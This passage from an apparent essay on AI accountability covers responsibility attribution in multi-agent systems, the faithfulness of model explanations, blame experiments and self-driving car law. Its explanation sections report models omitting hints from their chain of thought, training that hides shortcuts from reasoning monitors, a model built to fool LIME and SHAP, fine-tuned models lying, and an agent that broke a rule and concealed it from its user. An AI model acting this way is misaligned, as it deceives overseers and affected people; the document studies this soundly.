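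Du and Chen prove that AUDITA never finds an agent culpable if the agent's own signed conduct complied with its duties, even if others conspire against it. In 600 simulated attacks, dishonest agents with valid keys made a compliant agent a real cause of the harm, for example by sending a harmful command whenever they received an ordinary message from it. AUDITA reported the compliant agent as a cause in all 600 attacks but never as culpable. If someone deletes evidence, the range of possible responsibility widens, and the verdict shows whose messages are missing.

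These guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- The incident can be rerun exactly. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't do this and would have to settle for statistical evidence from repeated runs.
- Agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the record, AUDITA missed 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not blame anyone wrongly.
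- Nobody steals a key.

They also prove a limit on any auditor, human or machine, who judges from the record alone. If agents that follow every rule can still make honest mistakes, no such auditor can both clear every compliant agent and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. To do both, the auditor would need to know the right answer to the task.

Du and Chen tested a team of language-model agents on school mathematics problems and measured how far each method's responsibility figures were from the reference figures. The error was 0.159 for AUDITA, 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language-model judge. In another test, they simulated 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. AUDITA assigned no blame, but the judge named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "none". The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and newer models might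 do better.

The reference figures use the same definitions of responsibility and duty as AUDITA. A low error therefore shows that AUDITA applies those definitions reliably, but is little evidence that they are the right ones. All the evidence comes from simulations and software. On Who&When, whose logs nobody can rerun, a reduced version of AUDITA identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than the ordinary judges. The time needed for an exact calculation doubles with each additional suspect command, and AUDITA can handle at most about eight in a second.

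The most important result for accountability is that the verdict on who was culpable depends mostly on the standard of duty. When Du and Chen changed only that standard and kept the facts of each incident the same, the verdict changed in 69.8 per cent of incidents. In the benefits office, the clerk would be culpable if his written duties required him to check every refusal against the file, but not if they required him to object to errors he noticed. His degree of responsibility would be the same in both cases.

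### From the agent to the people behind it

A calculation of responsibility covers only the parties that the investigator includes. The manager who chose the two-objection rule had no share in the refusal because he was not in the model. Suppose the investigator adds him and counts choosing a one-objection rule as his correction. Any two of the four possible corrections would then have stopped the refusal, because they would produce either two objections or one objection under the one-objection rule. Each party now has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/4, so the manager bears as much responsibility as the clerk, although nobody's actions have changed.

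Benchmarks that require a method to name the responsible agent exclude the people who designed the system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces, which found that poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. If a workflow assigns no agent to check a figure, the person who designed the workflow is at fault. A method that must pick a step in the log will still pick one, and could be marked correct for it.

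Attribution can still help an account-taker decide which people to question. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were more reliable over many failures than on any single one, and all of them identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. If the benefits office learned that its model caused most wrongful refusals, it would have good grounds to question the supplier. Replays can also protect people, for instance by showing that a refusal would have happened whatever the clerk did.

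Attribution matters most when the office has paid the claimant and tries to recover the cost from the supplier. The two would have to agree on which acts count, what each side's duty was and how to divide the bill. They could settle these terms in the contract, before any claim arrives.

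## Are explanations true, and do they change who is blamed?

Much of an agent's log is the agent's own account of why it acted. If that account is false, a tribunal may question the wrong supplier and a claimant may dispute the wrong fact. Lima and colleagues raised a different concern in 2022, that explanations could lead people to blame the machine instead of its designers. Researchers have so far found many false explanations but little evidence that explanations protect developers from blame.

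### How to test an explanation

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually start by changing one input and seeing whether the decision changes, the same test that can show whether a lender's model used race. If the decision changes, they check whether the original explanation mentioned that input. Asking people whether an explanation sounds right does not show whether it is faithful, because a false explanation can sound right too.

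Suppose an agent refuses a benefit claim from a Brazilian and accepts the same claim from a local citizen. If the refusal letter mentions only a missing document, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the document was missing. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a tester has to run each version of the claim many times and compare the refusal rates.

This test detects influences that the agent's explanation leaves out. To check a reason the agent gave, the tester has to change that reason, for example by supplying the document and seeing whether the agent still refuses. Neither version will reveal an influence that nobody thought to change.

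### Early findings on post-hoc methods

Tests of this kind discredited some early methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined heat maps meant to highlight the parts of an image that led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's learned settings with random numbers. Some heat maps hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned.

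Post-hoc explanation methods can also contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and similar tools often rank the inputs to the same decision differently. The data scientists they interviewed often had no principled way to choose between them. If one tool pointed to a claimant's recent move and another to their income, a benefits office could send the claimant whichever explanation was less embarrassing to the office.

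A developer can even design a model to deceive these tools, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). The tools test a model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built a model that could recognise such copies and judged them by a harmless feature, while judging real people by their race. As a result, the explanations tended to point to the harmless feature. An auditor can make this trick harder by using realistic cases, such as a genuine application with one entry changed.

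Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but these explanations have been no more reliable than earlier kinds. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern.

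### Whether reasoning models mention the hints they use

Newer models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the text to reach its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this idea.

Researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Others were improper, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

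Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. For the improper hints, the figures were 20 and 29 per cent. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, where people most need to check the reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers also tried to improve the rate by rewarding a model for correct answers on difficult tasks. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to choose those answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in under 2 per cent of cases.

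These models were from early 2025, and the rates for current ones may differ. The questions were also easy enough that a model could use a hint without writing about it. An agent that plans a task over many steps may have to write down more of what it relies on, but it could still leave out a reason such as a claimant's nationality.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

A developer who sees cheating in a model's written reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to write about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a small training run did this by accident. The run was meant to discourage shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also applied to the written reasoning. The run was not part of any model Google released.

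Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions became 26 per cent more common. A monitor that counted such terms would have wrongly indicated great progress. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

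In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The penalised run was a single small one, though, and even at its end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post on Google's blog, Dragan and Popa (2026) give that run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

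Not penalizing the reasoning may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on a small open model that solved puzzles, describes a similar effect when training penalizes only the final answer. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so the reasoning affects the answer that follows. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that avoid the penalty, training will also reinforce that kind of reasoning.

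If regulators fined companies whenever an agent's reasoning contained a discriminatory remark, companies would have a motive to train the remarks away, and the discrimination might continue unseen. It would be safer to penalise discriminatory decisions and use the reasoning only as evidence. Regulators should also ask whether the developer ever trained the model based on how its reasoning looked.

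Cheng adds that some models are good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. By his account, Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a test of this ability than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet. A court that receives a reassuring reasoning trace from an older model may therefore not know how much weight to give it.

### How fine-tuning and prompts change a model's reasons

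Developers can also change a model's explanations without meaning to hide anything. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three mid-sized open models, training them further on a small set of examples. One version of each model learned everyday rules about fairness and cheating from a public dataset based partly on Reddit discussions. Another learned the opposite rules, written by GPT-5 mini.

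The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In some, an assistant discovered that its user was hiding something from a partner, such as an addiction. In others, an administrator found that favouritism had decided an appointment. Each model had to either conceal or reveal the information and give its reasons. Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

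The original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40 per cent of the sample and moral principles in another 40 per cent. After training on the opposite rules, the model gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, in 85 per cent. A system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever sets up the model, could reverse this. When the prompt called for honesty and fairness, every sampled reason was moral. A prompt for the opposite attitude made the original model give self-interested reasons 85 per cent of the time, without extra training.

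Nguyen and colleagues read only 180 responses per model, 20 for each of nine combinations of training and prompt, so 85 per cent is 17 responses. Among the other models, Pixtral gave self-interested reasons in about 65 per cent of its sample, but its reasons were often incoherent. Qwen was more resistant and still gave moral reasons about 70 per cent of the time.

It is harder to say whether the models' choices got worse, because Nguyen and colleagues treat concealment as the safe option when they set up the dilemmas but as the misaligned one when they discuss the results. However concealment is classified, the retrained model chose to lie in one published example by stating that an investigation had found no problems when executives had intervened.

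The retrained LLaMA model also gave coherent justifications for bad answers. In a larger test with 1,819 cases per version, 63 per cent of its responses broke the relevant norm but were internally consistent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. It sometimes used the language of safety, for instance describing a refusal to disclose something as setting a clear boundary. An account-taker who treats a coherent explanation as a sign of good conduct could easily be misled.

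Nguyen and colleagues think such explanations are still useful as testimony. They argue that accountability depends on the account a party offers rather than on processes nobody can observe. This argument has some merit, since courts cannot observe a human witness's thoughts either. But a court can cross-examine a witness, compare the answers with other evidence and punish perjury. A model faces no penalty for giving a false reason, and the company that deploys it can change the reasons it gives by editing a prompt.

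The study also does not show that self-interest caused the models' choices. The retraining data contained many self-interested justifications, and the retrained models' answers closely matched its wording, so the models may have copied the phrases without being guided by them. A simple test would be to rewrite a dilemma so that concealment no longer protected anyone's reputation. If the model still concealed the information, its stated reason probably did not lead to the choice.

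### What a court or regulator could still learn

An unreliable explanation can still be evidence, especially when it mentions something that the company would rather not admit. Suppose nationality influences 100 of an agent's 1,000 refusals, and the agent mentions it in a quarter of those 100 cases (the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints) and in none of the others. Then 975 explanations omit nationality, including 75 for refusals that it influenced. For a claimant who receives one of these 975 explanations, the omission lowers the chance that nationality mattered only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

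A regulator with access to all the records would find 25 explanations that mention nationality. Even if it read only 200 records at random, the chance of finding none would be under 1 per cent. It could then rerun the suspicious cases with a different nationality to confirm that nationality influenced the decisions. This is one reason to let a public body inspect many decisions instead of leaving each claimant to challenge one. The regulator would lose this advantage if the developer had trained the model never to mention nationality.

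A trace can also show what information an agent had. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official Google and Kaggle tutorial that received an unexpected response from one of its software tools. In its written reasoning, the agent identified a clear rule in its instructions, noted that it could comply by refusing the request, and discussed what an evaluator would be able to see. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its answer to the user.

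If such an agent harmed someone, the trace would help a court, though it would not prove guilt the way an employee's memo might. The deployer could not claim that the rule was missing from the instructions or that the agent had no lawful option. The court could also ask whether anyone at the company monitored the traces, since a reader would have noticed the breach. The final answer alone would have revealed none of this, so a company that stores only what its agent tells users discards the more useful evidence.

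An explanation also gives an account-taker a claim to test. If a benefits office tells a claimant that a missing document led to the refusal, the tribunal can order a rerun with the document included. If the agent refuses again, the office must answer for giving a false account, whatever the agent's real reason was. To allow such tests, the office must keep the system prompt with its other records, and the supplier should be able to say how it fine-tuned the model.

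A blind test could largely settle whether a particular agent's explanations are faithful. Outside testers would plant influences, including unlawful ones such as a claimant's nationality, in realistic tasks without telling the developer which ones. If the explanations mentioned nearly all the influences that changed a decision, and altering the stated reasons also changed decisions, a court could give the explanations substantial weight. If they mentioned only a quarter of those influences, as in Anthropic's test, they would be a poor way to meet the European Court of Justice's requirement to describe the principles actually applied. The testers would have to repeat the test after each significant update to the agent.

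### Three experiments on blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested whether explanations change who gets the blame, in a study of 1,153 people in the United States. Each participant read a short story about a decision by an AI system, then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation that used it deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

In the first experiment, a technology firm's AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Some participants read a rejection with no explanation. Others read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or that the system had rejected her because she was a woman.

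The second experiment was set in a hospital emergency room. Taylor arrived with symptoms of a heart attack, and the AI system classified her as non-critical. Depending on the version of the scenario, the system gave no reason, gave the reason that she had no pre-existing conditions, or gave the reason that she was a woman. After eight hours, she either received medication or died, also depending on the version.

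The third experiment varied the hospital story. Taylor was either a woman or African American, and had symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure. Race was a more realistic reason than gender, because doctors have used race in some decisions about kidney disease. The table shows the average blame in each experiment.

| Experiment | Who is rated | No explanation | Ordinary reason | Discriminatory reason |
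|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (209 people) | AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| | Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| | Firm | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| Hospital (406 people) | AI system | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| | Developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| | Hospital | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
| Hospital, varied (538 people) | AI system | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| | Developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| | Hospital | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |

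An ordinary reason did not reliably change how much participants blamed anyone, compared with no explanation. A discriminatory reason increased the developer's blame in every experiment. Lima and colleagues measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the differences between participants' ratings that a factor accounts for, once the other factors are set aside. The type of explanation had a large effect on the developer's blame in the hiring experiment (0.17) and medium effects in the hospital experiments (0.06 and 0.07).

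The effect on blame for the organisation that used the system was weaker, at 0.08 in the hiring experiment and only 0.02 and 0.01 in the hospital experiments. In the hospital experiments, participants did not reliably blame the hospital more when the system gave a discriminatory reason than when it gave no explanation. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether Taylor died (0.07 and 0.08). Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. On this view, a developer can prevent unfair reasoning, and a hospital decides how the system affects patients.

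Participants blamed the AI system no more when it gave a discriminatory reason than when it gave no explanation, even when it openly stated an illegal reason. Perhaps they doubted that a machine can be prejudiced. Their ratings depended much more on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Some wrote that nobody can blame software and gave the system ratings close to zero. Others wrote that the system had made the decision and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

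Lima and colleagues sorted these comments into categories. Together, the categories and the experimental conditions accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI system, compared with 3 per cent for the conditions alone. The difference probably exaggerates the importance of people's general attitudes, because participants wrote the comments to justify the ratings they had just given.

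In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the system had learned how to prioritise patients without explicit rules from its developers. Matthias would expect this to weaken the case for blaming the developers. The information made no significant difference to blame, but it barely changed how much control participants thought the developers had, so the experiment did not really test Matthias's argument.

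### The prediction and the results

The experiments do not support the prediction that Lima and colleagues made in 2022. With an ordinary reason, blame for the AI system was slightly lower in the first two experiments and slightly higher in the third, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants who wrote that the machine was to blame also blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did.

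The experiments don't rule out a smaller effect, or two effects that cancel each other out. The explanation "You do not have the necessary experience" makes the system seem to act on reasons, which might increase the blame it receives, but it also suggests that the rejection was justified, which might reduce that blame. A better comparison would include an explanation that describes how the system reached its decision without making the decision seem justified.

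The experiments did not test the 2022 paper's other warning, that explanations might shift blame onto the person affected, because no participant rated how much blame Taylor deserved. Participants also did not read counterfactual explanations, which seem the most likely kind to shift blame this way.

According to Lima and colleagues, a 2006 experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds did find that people blamed a robot's users less when the robot explained why it had made a mistake. The results may differ because explaining a mistake shows that something went wrong inside the machine, which can clear the people using it. The explanations in the newer experiments justified the AI systems' decisions and didn't mention any mistake. If a benefits agent wrote "I used an old address by mistake", people might blame the office less than if it wrote "we received no reply".

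The hiring experiment also shows why false explanations matter for blame. The developer's blame rating was 5.25 when the system gave Taylor's gender as its reason and 3.78 when it cited her experience. If a system rejected her because of her gender but cited her experience, its developer could expect about 1.5 points less blame than if it gave the real reason. Slack and colleagues had already shown that a developer can build a system that hides its real reason this way, and Anthropic's results suggest that a model may leave out the real reason without anyone planning it.

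Giving ratings on a seven-point scale is also very different from holding someone to account. Participants spread blame across several parties and gave the developer and the organisation more responsibility than the AI system for making sure the decision was right, which is encouraging, but they did not have to decide whom to complain to, sue or punish. They had not been harmed themselves either, and people may react differently to a machine that has just refused their own claim.

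A more decisive experiment would have a real agent turn down people's requests, then let them choose where to send a complaint. Researchers would vary whether the agent gave no explanation, an ordinary reason, a counterfactual or an admission of error, and would ask participants how much they blamed themselves. If those who received explanations complained less often about the company and more often about the machine or themselves, the 2022 warning would be right after all. If complaints went to the company equally often in every group, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small shift, regulators could stop worrying that explanations protect companies from blame and concentrate on whether the explanations are true.

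## Self-driving cars: who answers when one breaks the law

People in an experiment can spread blame over as many parties as they like, but prosecutors, juries and regulators have to decide whom to charge, fine or stop. They have been doing this for self-driving cars since 2018, at first by working out who was answerable after each crash. California and the United Kingdom have since passed laws that specify in advance who is answerable, and California has started to apply its law.

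### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, published its findings in 2019.

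The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Once the software registered an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

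The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez kept looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, rarely checking what its operators did, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two operators to one.

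Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, a county attorney announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Unlike the clerk in the benefits office, she could have prevented the harm by herself if she had been doing her job. But the managers who removed the second operator and the engineers who added the delay also contributed to the death, and none of them was charged.

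Prosecutors could build a case against Vasquez from phone records and a video of her face without understanding the software, but engineers had to understand it to fix it. Uber removed the one-second delay, left the Volvo's own braking switched on and went back to two operators. It made these changes before prosecutors had charged anyone, so the prosecution cannot have been the reason for them. Uber had sold its self-driving division by the time Vasquez was sentenced.

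### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and that it was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

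Cruise met regulators the next day. According to a law firm's report that the company commissioned, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging by then. Cruise intended to let the regulators see the whole video, but the internet connection was poor and nobody pointed out what the video showed. The law firm blamed bad judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive them.

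On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then faced three penalties for its incomplete account: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and a criminal fine of $500,000 under an agreement in which it admitted submitting a false report.

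None of these fines depended on why the software had pulled over. That explanation mattered for the recall, in which Cruise changed how 950 cars respond after a collision. Cruise had a clear video and knew what was in it, so the software's opacity was not what kept regulators uninformed. Even a perfect trace of the software's decisions is little use to regulators if the company leaves out the worst part of what happened.

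The fines came to about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing its cost and growing competition, so no one can know whether Cruise would have become more candid.

The California DMV can still stop a fleet if the manufacturer gives it false information. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules allow it to suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer misrepresents safety information about its driving system. It can also suspend a permit with 30 days' notice if the manufacturer submits misleading data of any kind or ignores a request for information.

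### The Benavides verdict

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. In 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down to find it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was responsible, because he was pressing the accelerator and so overriding Autopilot's speed control. The company said it would appeal.

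Unlike the Arizona prosecutors, the jury held both the inattentive driver and the company responsible for the crash. It assigned Tesla half as much fault as McGee but ordered the company to pay far more than his share, because punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct and are not divided according to fault.

The plaintiffs' case was about choices people had made, so the jury didn't need to know how Autopilot's learned model had processed the scene. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored them too weakly and exaggerated what the system could do. Records still mattered a great deal. Tesla said it could not find important crash data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. The plaintiffs used them to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead.

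The verdict came six years after the crash, so it is hard to credit it with making Autopilot safer. By then, Tesla had already strengthened its warnings to inattentive drivers through a December 2023 recall of about two million cars, which followed a federal investigation.

### A notice to the manufacturer

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi belonged to Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs California's largest driverless fleet. The officers could not write a ticket because the state's tickets for moving violations had to go to a licensed driver.

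Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, requires the notice to give at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. Under the DMV's rules, an officer who has stopped a car is to leave the notice with its registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous.

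| | Driver's ticket | Notice of noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | The person who was driving | The manufacturer |
| Is there a fine? | Yes | No |
| Whose record does it affect? | One driver's | The company that runs the fleet |
| What must they explain? | Nothing, if they pay | Whatever the DMV asks about the incident |
| Worst outcome | The driver loses their licence | The manufacturer loses its permit |

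The most important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that the manufacturer may have to give a reason for the violation, while a driver who runs a red light can pay the fine without giving one. The DMV is not required to ask for a reason, but after a notice it can demand video, sensor data and the software's braking and steering commands. It can also ask which software version the car was running, what contributed to the incident and what the company has done to prevent another.

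In a Los Angeles Times report, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman says the notice goes to the manufacturer because only the manufacturer can correct the car's behaviour. The DMV reviews each notice, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix. It can restrict or suspend the permit if the company cannot fix the problem or keeps breaking the law. A notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it.

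This is a sensible design for software, because every car running the same version is likely to make the same mistake. But the system depends on officers seeing the violation and, after a traffic stop, on the manufacturer passing on the complaint against itself. It also covers only cars that can drive without a person monitoring them. A Californian using a driver-assistance system like Autopilot is still the driver and gets the ticket.

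### Eight thousand parking tickets

Parking is different, because a city can ticket a parked car whether or not it has a driver. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives figures from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency. Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, for a total of 8,309. The fines up to 17 July came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024.

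Waymo received about 80 per cent more tickets per day in 2026 than in 2025, so nearly a million dollars in fines did not stop the violations. The increase does not prove that its cars now park worse, since Waymo was expanding and does not say how many cars it has in the city. Tickets per trip may even have fallen.

Waymo's cars received 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, and 369 outside a garage two blocks away. The company could presumably keep its cars from stopping at these addresses without anyone needing to understand a learned model. Similarly, more than three-quarters of its tickets in Austin, Texas, had a single cause, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) identifies that cause as stopping in tow-away zones and puts the city's fines at $9,325.

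Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gazetteer SF that fines this small mean nothing to Waymo and will not change its behaviour. The company replied that it pays its tickets like any other driver and keeps improving where its cars park.

San Francisco's system also requires no account from Waymo. The company belongs to a city programme that combines a fleet's tickets into one invoice, and members cannot contest them. It pays without having to say why a car was in a bus stand. In Bovens's terms, there is a consequence but no explanation or debate. In November 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described a Waymo driving through the city with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

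### Blocking an ambulance

A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance can cost a life. DeGeurin reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026) that up to five Waymos got in the way of police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin. A statement from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, says that about 1,500 Waymos reportedly stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Emergency workers who tried to reach the companies waited up to 53 minutes.

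In response, Cortese wrote Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), a company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) makes this a civil penalty rather than a criminal one. A city or county lawyer has to sue for it, and the money goes to that city or county. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028.

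To win, the city's lawyers will mainly need to show how long the car was stuck. They won't have to show why it froze, and a company gains nothing by pleading that its software met an unusual situation. However, half an hour is a long time in an emergency. One of Cortese's own examples is a car stranded beside a grass fire near Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move it, so the company might owe nothing under the new law.

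The law's other requirements may do more good than the fine, because they make it easier to clear a blocked road regardless of what the software was doing. Companies must send a technician immediately when an emergency official asks for one, tell cities where their cars are during a fleet-wide failure, and give the DMV quarterly figures on response times, which the department will publish in summary form.

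### The freeway order

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in California, the strongest measure so far. The public learned of the order on 17 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports the grounds for it. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV also cited similar incidents on 18 May, and concluded that the repeated intrusions into construction zones made Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

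The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it can restrict one immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in place in the meantime.

Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets in California.

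The DMV could act on the repeated intrusions without knowing why the cars had entered the closure. Milder measures had already failed, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo paused freeway trips in May and recalled its cars over how they detected construction zones. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen intrusions into closed work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year, and in November its cars entered a closure again. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, likewise reports that the DMV found a hazard despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

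Explanation becomes important when Waymo asks the DMV to lift the order. The company has to submit data and show that it has corrected the problem. Test results might be enough, even if nobody could explain the learned part of the system. But Waymo must have believed that its earlier fix worked, since it went back to the freeways. The DMV therefore has good reason to ask what caused the November incidents and why the company's tests did not predict them.

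The order changed where the cars drive, but it is not yet clear whether it makes them better at recognising a closed lane. It gives Waymo a far stronger reason to improve them than a $115 ticket does, because the company loses part of its service until it succeeds.

A ban could also lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human drivers for freeway trips. Waymo claims that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The figure is the company's own and covers all its driverless miles, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around construction crews. Closing only the roads where the problem arose was a reasonable compromise.

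### Britain's answer in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California in settling who is responsible. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. The government must also set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which gives courts and regulators a standard that does not depend on how the software works.

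The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, they are immune from offences that result from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They keep other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so, after which they are responsible for the driving again. When a car travels with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

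The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because British law would treat both as drivers. Vasquez was testing a car that no government had authorised to drive itself, and McGee was using a driver-assistance system. The Act addresses one of the complaints against Tesla by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when it has no authorisation to do so.

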